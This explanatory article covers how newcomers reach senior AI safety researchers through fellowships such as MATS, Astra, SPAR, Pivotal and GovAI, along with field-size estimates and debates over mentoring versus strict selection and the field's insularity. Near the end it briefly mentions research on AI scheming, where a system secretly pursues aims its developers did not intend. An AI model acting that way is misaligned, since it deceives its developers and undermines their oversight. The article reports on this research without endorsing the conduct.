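# How newcomers reach senior AI safety researchers: mentoring, gatekeeping and field-building programmes

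## How newcomers reach established AI safety researchers

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The technical work covers how such systems behave, how to test them and how to keep them under control, and the policy work covers the laws, standards and institutions around them. The field is young and small, and newcomers often enter it through people already there, who supervise them, vouch for them and hire them. Here, a senior researcher is someone established enough to set a research direction and supervise others, and a mentor is a senior researcher who regularly guides a newcomer's project.

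Gatekeeping is the control that established people have over who gets supervision, jobs, funding or a hearing. The term implies no blame here, since anyone with forty applicants and room for two students must turn most of them away. Formal access follows a published procedure, such as the one for joining a fellowship, a time-limited and usually paid programme that pairs newcomers, called fellows, with mentors. Informal access is contact outside any such procedure, through an email, an introduction, a shared office or an event. Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a research field, as distinct from doing the research, and it includes organising fellowships, events and introductions.

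### What a mentor supplies

Mentors usually begin by giving a newcomer a problem to work on. Choosing one takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to narrow them enough to finish, and beginners rarely have much of it. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship in Berkeley and London, divides its places into streams, each belonging to one mentor or team. One stream, which many mentors share, opens with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows try out the ones they like for about a week and then state their preferences. From the second week, the person who pitched a project acts as its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it. Other mentors share decisions with fellows differently. Those of a cybersecurity stream assign the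 direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically, mentor and fellow choose a project together.

Fellows then get feedback from their mentors. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages in between. At ARC, two or three hours is not uncommon. One mentor in AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to, spends the hour on the fellow's research log and typically answers questions within two days. Because an hour a week leaves a lot uncovered, MATS also employs research managers, who support fellows with planning, feedback and progress so that mentors don't have to. They meet with most fellows and mentors every week.

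Some of what researchers discuss in these meetings never appears in papers, such as when to abandon an experiment or how far to trust a pleasing result. This tacit knowledge is hard to teach deliberately. Arthur Conmy, who mentors a MATS stream on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), tells applicants that he can steer a project more easily than he can teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. But Aryan Bhatt recalls that his mentor at Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, taught him a lot about doing good research. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood and is himself an Astra mentor. Programmes publish the recollections of their most successful alumni, so his account does not show how often mentoring goes this well.

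Experiments on large models also cost more than most beginners can afford. MATS gives each fellow in its Winter 2027 cohort $24,000 for computing. Constellation budgets about $15,000 a month in computing for each fellow doing empirical research, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, budgets about the same in its own fellowship.

Finally, mentors can give newcomers credibility by co-authoring papers with them and providing references. Fellows who stay on in the shared MATS stream after the programme usually become first or joint first author of a paper written with their mentors. But newcomers already need references to reach the mentors whose references would count most, since MATS asks every applicant for two referees and OpenAI (2026) requires reference contacts for its new fellowship.

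### The routes in

Doctoral supervision is the oldest and slowest route. A doctoral student gets several years of one supervisor's attention, but few supervisors work on AI safety. A 2025 count of the field's organisations includes only about a dozen research groups built around one professor, each with three to fifteen people.

Fellowships fit something like this into a few months, and MATS compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors. For Winter 2027, MATS applicants began with a general form, two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. Applicants who passed these stages applied to particular streams, whose mentors could interview them, set them further work and rank their preferred candidates. A matching process then determined offers using both mentors'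 and applicants' rankings. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on MATS alone in the previous winter's round, without receiving an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for individual streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The most selective fellowships admit only a few percent of applicants.

Mentors choose applicants even earlier at Pivotal, a fellowship in London. Until 2025, its staff selected fellows first and then found them mentors. Applicants now apply to named mentors whose projects they can already see (Pivotal, 2025). Projects are therefore better defined at the start, but a strong candidate whom no listed mentor wants cannot get a place in that round.

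An unsolicited email takes far less effort than a formal application. It involves no deadline, form or referee, though the recipient has no obligation to reply. Newcomers often ask for something modest, such as comments on a draft or a half-hour call, and a good exchange can grow into a project. An introduction from a mutual contact serves the same purpose and gives the newcomer some added credibility.

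Newcomers who work in the same building as senior researchers can talk to them without emailing first. Constellation's research centre in Berkeley has more than 300 visitors a week, with shared meals every day and seminars every week. Martin Soto, an Astra alumnus at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI), says endless conversations with his mentor and everyone else in the building helped him. The London Initiative for Safe AI plays a similar role. Pivotal's fellows work there. Larkin notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) that fellows of LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in which small teams carry a project through to publication, do too. A fellowship is one way to get a desk in such a place, so formal admission also brings informal access. Conferences offer less of this contact, and only for a few days at a time.

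Some newcomers reverse the usual order by first publishing research, which senior people then come across. It may be a paper, a replication, a piece of software or a forum essay. Open contests serve the same purpose, and Larkin lists a three-day hackathon from Apart Research and an estimation challenge from ARC, both in late 2026. ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers who want to move into the field, publishes its full curriculum, so people who do not get a place can still prepare by working through the exercises.

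Newcomers to AI policy have their own routes, including placements in governments and think tanks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London runs two kinds of fellowship. Participants in the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* choose their own project. Those in the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* work on a project pitched by GovAI or a partner organisation. In summer 2026, the partners included the UK AI Security Institute. Applied fellows can therefore show an institution what they can do before it has a job to fill.

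People who want to run organisations, manage operations or organise events have fewer formal routes into the field than aspiring researchers do. Research fellowships select for research skill, and for most of these people a personal connection is still the most likely way to get a first job.

### From a small circle to formal programmes

One researcher who was around in 2015 estimates that at most thirty people were then working on existential risk from AI. A group that small needs no admissions procedure, because its members can know one another and a newcomer joins by getting to know some of them.

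MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, under the name SERI MATS. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the programme now covers seven tracks, from empirical research and theory to biosecurity and the founding of new organisations. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 of its fellows. Two further stages now follow the original 10 to 12 weeks, and all three together could in principle last more than three years. Fellows can first apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts roughly 80% of those who applied got one. The next stage is a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agenda. According to Larkin, it takes up to 30 researchers a year, at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

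MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure reflects both the programme's counterfactual effect (the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it) and a selection effect, because the people MATS chose already differed from those it turned down.

AI companies started their own programmes later. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and it now also offers places outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from a university careers office, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance alongside AI safety and security. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot programme for outside researchers, with workspace at Constellation.

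Other programmes grew by asking less of both participants and mentors. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, at 5 to 20 hours a week, and requires no earlier research experience. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, which its organisers called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. Running that many projects takes many mentors, so SPAR sets a lower bar for them. It accepts people late in a PhD, or with about the experience of a MATS fellow, who can give 2 to 10 hours a week. Some of its mentors are therefore only a few years ahead of the people they guide, and senior only by comparison. Smaller in-person programmes grew too. A contributor to the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3–5% acceptance rate fellowship* reports that Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

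The table gives the terms of seven programmes as of 2026, mostly from the organisers' pages. The figure for GovAI's pay comes from *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)* on After School Africa, a listing site. The last column covers access to an AI company's internal systems, which can include models and tools that outsiders never see.

| Programme | Length and place | Pay and resources | Mentors | Internal access |
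|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks; Berkeley or London | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, housing and food | Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, ARC and elsewhere | No company host |
| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months; Berkeley | $8,400 a month; about $15,000 a month for computing in empirical work | Researchers at Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and think tanks; grantmakers | No company host |
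| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend; about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic researchers | Not specified in the call for applicants |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027; Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend, computing support | OpenAI staff | No |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time; remote | None, as of SPAR's 2025 terms | Professionals and researchers from late-PhD level up | No company host |
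| Pivotal | 9 weeks; London | £6,000 or £8,000, with travel, meals and help with housing | Researchers from outside organisations | No company host |
| GovAI | 3 months; London | £12,000 (After School Africa) | GovAI staff or its wider network | No company host |

Astra's terms are from the cohort that began in January 2026. In early November, Larkin found only an expression-of-interest form open for the next cohort. Larkin also lists AI Safety Camp, which scheduled its team applications for 13 to 29 November 2026.

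OpenAI is the only organiser here that says outright whether its fellows get access to internal systems. They do not, and instead receive API credits, which give them the same kind of access to the company's models that paying customers have. Their mentors, however, know the company's systems from the inside.

### The size of the field

Nobody has taken a census of the AI safety field, but one author estimated in September 2025 that it had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work, even if two people share it. The author used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. He then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people in each, based on its team page, LinkedIn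 and its publications. For example, he guessed 40 technical people for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind.

Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counted about 18 technical staff there, where the list had 10, and said the list also missed several Chinese institutes and academics who do safety work without calling it that. One organisation appeared twice, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the technical total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Even doubled, the total would be tiny compared with the AI industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000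 people in the United States alone worked on developing AI systems in March 2026.

The number of people passing through fellowships looks large by comparison. An estimate from spring 2026 puts the number of fellows finishing research programmes that year at 2,000 to 2,500. It relies on its author's unpublished count, which others cannot yet check, so it deserves less confidence than the count of organisations, which is itself rough.

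The first number also measures how much work is going on at a given time, while the second counts the people who pass through in a year. A SPAR participant who works five hours a week counts as one fellow, as does a MATS fellow who works forty, and SPAR has taken about 300 people in a single round. Someone who does two fellowships in a year may count twice. If all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows worked full-time for twelve weeks, they would do about 460 to 580 full-time years of work, and because many are part-time, the true figure must be lower. For mentoring, though, the number of fellows matters more than their hours, since a part-time fellow also needs help choosing a problem and someone to read the draft. On these estimates, the field takes in roughly two fellows a year for every full-time post, and only some of the people in those posts are senior enough to supervise anyone.

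## Two answers to scarce senior time: more mentoring, or stricter selection

If the field takes in about two fellows a year for every full-time post, senior researchers cannot guide them all. The people who have written most about the problem accept this but disagree on the remedy. Some want to train more supervisors and build programmes around them. Others would reserve senior researchers' existing time for a few exceptional newcomers, because they expect those newcomers to produce most of the valuable research and think weaker entrants use up attention.

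### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, which published his study as *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. They included founders and heads of teams and programmes, and worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies.

Teichman argues that plenty of talented junior researchers want to join, but a senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality drops, even when there is money to pay them all. Organisations that grow too fast for their senior staff to keep up overwhelm them. To avoid this, organisations hire people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and be useful at once. Teichman calls the result hyper-selectivity.

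An employer with no supervision to spare also has to avoid hiring mistakes, and the usual evidence about candidates is limited. A paper, for instance, does not show how much of the thinking came from a co-author. Interviewees put far more weight on having worked with the candidate, or on a reference from a trusted colleague whose standards they knew. Teichman calls such a reference calibrated. Ordinary academic references are not, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". On this account, fellowships matter so much in hiring because they let trusted people watch a candidate work for months.

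Job seekers therefore face the same circular problem as fellowship applicants, who need references to reach the mentors whose references count most. Hiring only people who can already work alone is sensible for each employer, but it does little to produce the next generation of supervisors, which harms the field as a whole.

Teichman presents the study as a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a given view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, few of the interviews concerned governance, and the sample did not include newcomers whom employers turn away. MATS also runs the kind of programme the study favours. Some of the larger organisations had room to take on and train more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them, so a lack of supervisors does not explain every case.

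Job advertisements fit Teichman's account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), an unofficial count, covers 69 roles open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, meaning the role had a junior title or required at most two years' experience, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes the large AI companies and unadvertised jobs, and it doesn't show why employers want senior people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also finds a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people to mentor them. The review relies on what the field's organisations say about themselves, so it gives his conclusion only limited independent support.

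His study updates *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, which drew on 31 interviews. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

### Training more people who can supervise

Teichman's interviewees wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They also wanted to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month project often fails to separate people who are independent from people who do well only under close supervision. Some instead suggested a four-week work trial, which would let an employer screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. The two ideas are compatible, because four weeks may be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, while independence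 takes longer to show.

Other training proposals would have technical fellows practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies, and policy fellows work inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Researchers would also learn more about related subjects such as forecasting and the economics of computing power.

This list would do more to help employers choose people than to help anyone supervise them. A standard evaluation makes a mentor's judgement easier to pass on, but the mentor still has to spend months forming that judgement. Teichman's last and more ambitious priority is to develop people who need less and less guidance and eventually mentor others.

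Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and advised Teichman on the study, argues for expansion at greater length in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. By his figures, applications from would-be MATS fellows were growing 80% a year, but the number of working researchers was growing only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years, and tenfold growth would need about 33% a year. Kidd blames the slow growth on a lack of training programmes and of people who found organisations, and he wants the field to give founders more status and money. He thinks the shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers has also produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

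By his figures, though, MATS is evidently not short of willing mentors. Applications to mentor there were growing even faster, 2.2-fold a year, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for its winter 2026 programme. It may instead be short of applicants whom the selection committee rates highly enough, or of the money and space to host more mentors.

Some of the people MATS turns down might become good mentors with practice. In MATS's evaluation of an earlier cohort, mentors estimated that their own mentoring had improved by 18% on average. Another source of mentors is people who are already senior in other fields. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) reported that about 10% of MATS participants were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS hoped to raise that share.

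The general case for this kind of work is the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) compares spending a little time on research with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. The friend's career would nearly double what the first person achieves in a lifetime. Bergal says the argument holds only if people can reliably influence the careers of others as talented as themselves, and that it also depends on how good their own research would have been. She makes grants at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety that supports MATS and Constellation, so she is defending her own line of work.

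Her main evidence on the first premise is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named, without prompting, a programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and that respondents who knew her team was running the survey may have thought of its grantees first. The survey also leaves out people who attended the same events but went into other work.

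She concludes that many recent hires at research organisations, including Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or joining programmes that bring people into the field. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that this work is underrated, but he would rather have active researchers spend more of their own time on it. His proposal matters more for access because it would give newcomers time with people doing the research.

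### Spending scarce time on the few

The argument for strict selection is that teaching takes senior researchers away from their own research. If they get far more done than beginners, each hour of teaching takes away an hour of unusually productive research, and the beginner has to turn out very well to make up for it. Many talented mathematicians and programmers become interested in AI safety each year, so senior researchers can set a high bar and still find students. A stricter version would aim even the field's outreach at the very best people, on the theory that anyone who needs a softened message or reassurance from peers is unlikely to think clearly about AI risk.

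Both camps accept that a few people produce much of the value. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide that encourages people to take up such work, describes talent as "heavy-tailed", meaning that top performers are considerably more productive than their peers. If so, recruiting more newcomers brings in more of these rare people, provided that someone can identify them afterwards. Those who favour strict selection doubt that they can be identified as reliably among a larger group.

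Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, makes this case in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd had written that he did not really understand the worry about diluting the field. He argued that if many weak candidates arrive, grantmakers and the more advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and funders can cut back as a last resort. He expected the total benefit to rise even if the average researcher got worse.

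Habryka replies that the filters would stop working. People who feel entitled to money or places turn against those who refuse them. Every way of judging talent then becomes less reliable, and in the worst case organised groups try to corrupt the field's judgement so that they can get in. He likens this to a lemons market, like the one for used cars, where buyers cannot tell good from bad and so distrust everything. Able newcomers would suffer too, because their applications and references would be weaker evidence of their ability.

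Kidd replies that, in his experience, the bar at MATS has risen with every programme for four years and rejected applicants have put little pressure on him to lower it, though he concedes that they may. Habryka's best example is the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades. Kidd thinks a field can survive that and that AI safety is far from it anyway, but neither he nor Habryka offers any measurements.

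Habryka does not object to mentoring itself. He wants more people to found organisations, but only those who have shown good strategic judgement by writing in public, or developed it over a long period with a mentor who has it. This policy would take fewer newcomers and give each of them more mentoring.

Other participants in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* raise "Eternal September" as a further problem with growth. The phrase comes from the early internet, when new users began to arrive in online forums faster than the old ones could teach them the customs. A field that grows too fast may likewise not have time to pass on what it knows. This is also a reason to want more mentors, since they teach the newcomers.

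The second drawback is that newcomers may work on the wrong thing. A former recruiter for workshops on AI risk recalls that his clearest effect on any participant was to send one to OpenAI to work on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. He points out that recruiters can redirect people's careers after a few conversations, when they still know little about them. However, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a contributor from MATS reports that eight times as many MATS alumni work in safety as in capabilities. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does, and on whether safety work at AI companies itself speeds up capabilities. Habryka thinks much of the growth in safety research has simply supplied those companies with talent.

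Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He finds it very unclear which has worked better, but considers MATS at least competitive, and he says the rule of thumb that would have advised people against working on MATS early on has held up poorly. His opinion carries some weight because he runs the organisation he is comparing with MATS. But MATS is highly selective, so its success also supports selection and does not show that a programme open to nearly everyone would do as well.

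Strict selection can miss good candidates, because the best evidence about a newcomer comes from working with them, which takes the senior time that selectors want to save. Kidd applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, before he joined the MATS pilot and went on to run the programme. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded after his time at MATS in 2023, would not exist without the programme. Bergal picked these stories because they ended well, so they show that filters miss people but not how often.

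### Whether MATS fellows got better or worse

Kidd and Habryka disagree most sharply about MATS itself. Habryka says it is obvious to him that the typical participant has got worse over several cohorts. Kidd points first to the acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% if only applicants who completed every stage are counted. Habryka replies that his own theory also predicts a falling rate. The figure cannot settle the disagreement, because the rate falls whenever more people apply, whether or not the extra applicants are any good.

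Kidd's better evidence is that fellows' ratings from mentors, job placements and scores on a standard coding test have all risen, although he gives no figures. Habryka suspects that ratings rose because MATS added mentors who mostly want skill in machine learning. Kidd concedes that this is basically right but considers it a strength of the programme. They disagree less about whether fellows have improved than about what makes a good fellow. Habryka wants people who care about the risk of human extinction and can reason about strategy. He claims that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might pose such a risk, which Kidd says is incorrect.

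Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts gives a more mixed report in the same discussion. He thought quality had slipped slightly. The fourth cohort had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. In the eighth, he met a few fellows who had hardly thought about extinction, though most were very concerned about it. If this one person's recollection is representative, MATS has got better at avoiding bad choices but worse at finding outstanding people, which would be a poor trade if a few outstanding people produce most of the value. Another participant suggests a simpler cause, which is that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the early cohorts, so fewer of them were left to apply to later ones.

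MATS has names for the kinds of people this dispute is about. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers help others get more done by managing projects, coordinating organisations and explaining research to people who might act on it. Teichman found that employers currently want Iterators most, though he thinks people who set new agendas may be worth more to the field. Kidd accepts that Connectors are a smaller share of each cohort than they once were, but he believes larger cohorts have generally brought in a greater number of them.

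### Too many researchers and too few generalists

A different complaint, centred on amplifiers, is that the field trains the wrong people. Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. They think the field already has more good ideas than it has people and political will to carry them out, and that it lacks generalists such as programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff and founders. Topaz co-founded Kairos, which itself provides a great deal of research training through SPAR.

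They count about seven fellowships for non-researchers, with roughly 300 places a year, and estimate that more than 20 research programmes take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year. This imbalance roughly matches the existing workforce, which they put at a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers. Their stronger evidence comes from hiring. Organisations told them that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may draw hundreds of applications but often yields no more than five people who meet the core requirements. These accounts are anecdotes from organisations in the authors' networks, supplemented by about 30 conversations with senior leaders, and include no figures for individual jobs.

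Those requirements include strong commitment to the mission and a working knowledge of AI safety. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* accepts that experienced outsiders can fill finance, legal and personnel jobs, but argues that people who run programmes or look after talent need to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities in it. That is reasonable, but people acquire such knowledge largely by spending time with others who have it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who described getting into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever made. Some of the missing generalists may therefore already exist but be struggling to enter the field. A group of 13 is too small to show how many there are, or how many of them employers would be right to refuse.

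Topaz and colleagues announced their own programme, the Generator Residency, in their post. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first cohort in Berkeley in 2026, whose projects included a workshop for experienced professionals and a talent directory shared between organisations. Kidd also favours this kind of recruitment, and on the podcast *Into AI Safety* he called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

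Supporters of stricter selection can welcome the complaint's claim that most additional researchers bring little, and supporters of more mentoring can welcome its call for people who build programmes. A good generalist could also ease the shortage of senior time by taking on some of a senior researcher's work. Topaz and colleagues say that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but expressly decline to say that they matter more.

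### Where the two camps part

A simple comparison shows what the camps are really disputing. Suppose a newcomer takes *h* hours of a senior researcher's time, which would otherwise have produced research worth *v* an hour. Let *p* be the chance that this help creates a useful contributor who would not have become one anyway, and *W* the value of that person's later work. Let *e* be any harm the newcomer's arrival does to everyone else, for instance by making applications harder to judge. Mentoring is worth the time when

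*p* × *W* > *h* × *v* + *e*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentoring takes 24 hours of a senior researcher's time and a success leads to 1,000 hours of work, each worth a third of an hour of the senior researcher's. If *e* is zero, mentoring is worth the time once *p* exceeds about 7%. Bergal and Kidd think that many newcomers exceed a threshold like this and that *e* is small. Habryka thinks *e* is large and grows as more people want to get in. Kidd would still have a mentor with room for three fellows take the three most promising, so the two sides can agree about what one mentor should do while disagreeing about whether the field should add a hundred more mentors.

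The formula depends on how many hours senior researchers have, how far research managers and AI tools can stretch those hours, and the counterfactual effect of mentors and fellowships. The more of the fellows' later success comes from selection, the lower *p* is.

Both answers also depend on whether anyone can tell early on who will do good research. If no one can, strict selection turns away many of the people it is meant to find. Poor selection would also hurt Kidd's plan, which relies on grantmakers and advanced programmes to keep standards up while the field grows.

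## Two challenges to reliance on senior approval: insularity and public work

Kidd and Habryka disagree about how many newcomers the field should admit, but both leave the choice of newcomers to people already in it. Critics of the field's insularity doubt that those people choose well. They think established researchers favour newcomers who share their assumptions, so each generation resembles the last. Others object that newcomers shouldn't need approval, since they can publish useful work and let anyone judge it.

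### How a field might reproduce itself

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make the argument about insularity in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), published in the journal First Monday. Ahmed trained in information studies and, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, studies who gets to define AI and its purposes. She and her co-authors treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions through which its members come to believe the same things.

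They first traced the origins of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and AI safety. They then analysed four mechanisms that develop these ideas and pass them on: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in her spare time. The four mechanisms could strengthen one another in a life like hers. Career advice gives her a plan, forecasts make it urgent, papers supply problems to work on, and prizes reward work on questions that the sponsors chose.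 By the time she is senior enough to select newcomers, she has absorbed the field's premises along with its techniques and may look for both in them.

Habryka's complaint about recent MATS fellows fits this account, because people who have spent years in the community can more easily show the concern about extinction that he looks for. He could fairly answer that a research group must check whether applicants understand the problem it exists to solve.

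Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed a large sum to effective altruism and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still strong afterwards.

Their article explains how ideas spread, but it doesn't show that mentors turn away able people who reject those ideas. It also appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about the special issue, contributors discuss the complaint that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science. If that is right, sending newcomers to conventional academic journals would only replace one set of gatekeepers with another.

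Ahmed has since criticised the community more sharply. The hosts of *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarise her as saying that it sustains itself by constantly reproducing its own urgency. People who believe that time is short have a reason to skip slow checks and work with those they already trust. But they may be right about the time left, and a history of how they came to their belief cannot show whether it is true.

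Some insiders also have doubts about recruitment. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* criticises the multiplier argument for bringing in "two other people like me" because, if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research. The words "like me" also suggest how the argument can narrow a field, since recruiters most easily recognise talent that resembles their own.

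### What counts as safety, and who works with whom

Selectors also need some idea of what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software already works in AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, however, that the definition does not fit how the field's own researchers and organisations talk.

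Laws and policies show the same disagreement. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a Californian bill mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a boundary object, a term loose enough for different communities to cooperate around without agreeing on its meaning. That looseness helps them draft an executive order together, but a fellowship applicant depends on whichever meaning the mentor has in mind.

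Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and looked at who had written with whom. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

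That figure makes the division look cleaner than it is. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone whose papers contain both safety and ethics keywords, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network.

Chance would also produce some of the separation. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two communities, which the study presents as a sign of fragility, but the share was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. A clearer difference is that five co-authorship steps connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

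The gap is real, but it may exist because researchers in any field tend to write with people who study the same thing, not because anyone refuses to work with outsiders. The network also excludes preprints and authors with only one paper in the collection. This removes 78% of the authors, probably including most newcomers.

### Friends, funders and fashions

The field's personal ties are easier to see than their effect on applicants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers and funders who share offices, houses and sometimes partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A small circle of donors connected to effective altruism also pays for much of newcomers' training, including MATS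 and ARENA. A newcomer whom this circle dislikes therefore has few other places to seek support.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he had recently chosen people for his new team, Dovetail, he found those he already knew much easier to consider. Faced with a stranger's application, he thinks, "Well, now I have to vet you." He was saving time, and any busy team leader has the same incentive, but the practice favours applicants who have already had the chance to meet him.

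Close ties can also narrow what people study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods.

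Academics are drawn to this area too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Although the area is fashionable, Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work there.

A close-knit group of researchers may also misjudge its own findings. Researchers quoted in Transformer worry about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A small, overlapping group wrote most of these papers, and many of its members already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compare them with the scientists who, some 50 years ago, overestimated apes' ability to use language. The critics take scheming seriously as a risk but want stronger evidence for it. People with different expectations might help to supply that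 evidence.

### Why the field built its own institutions

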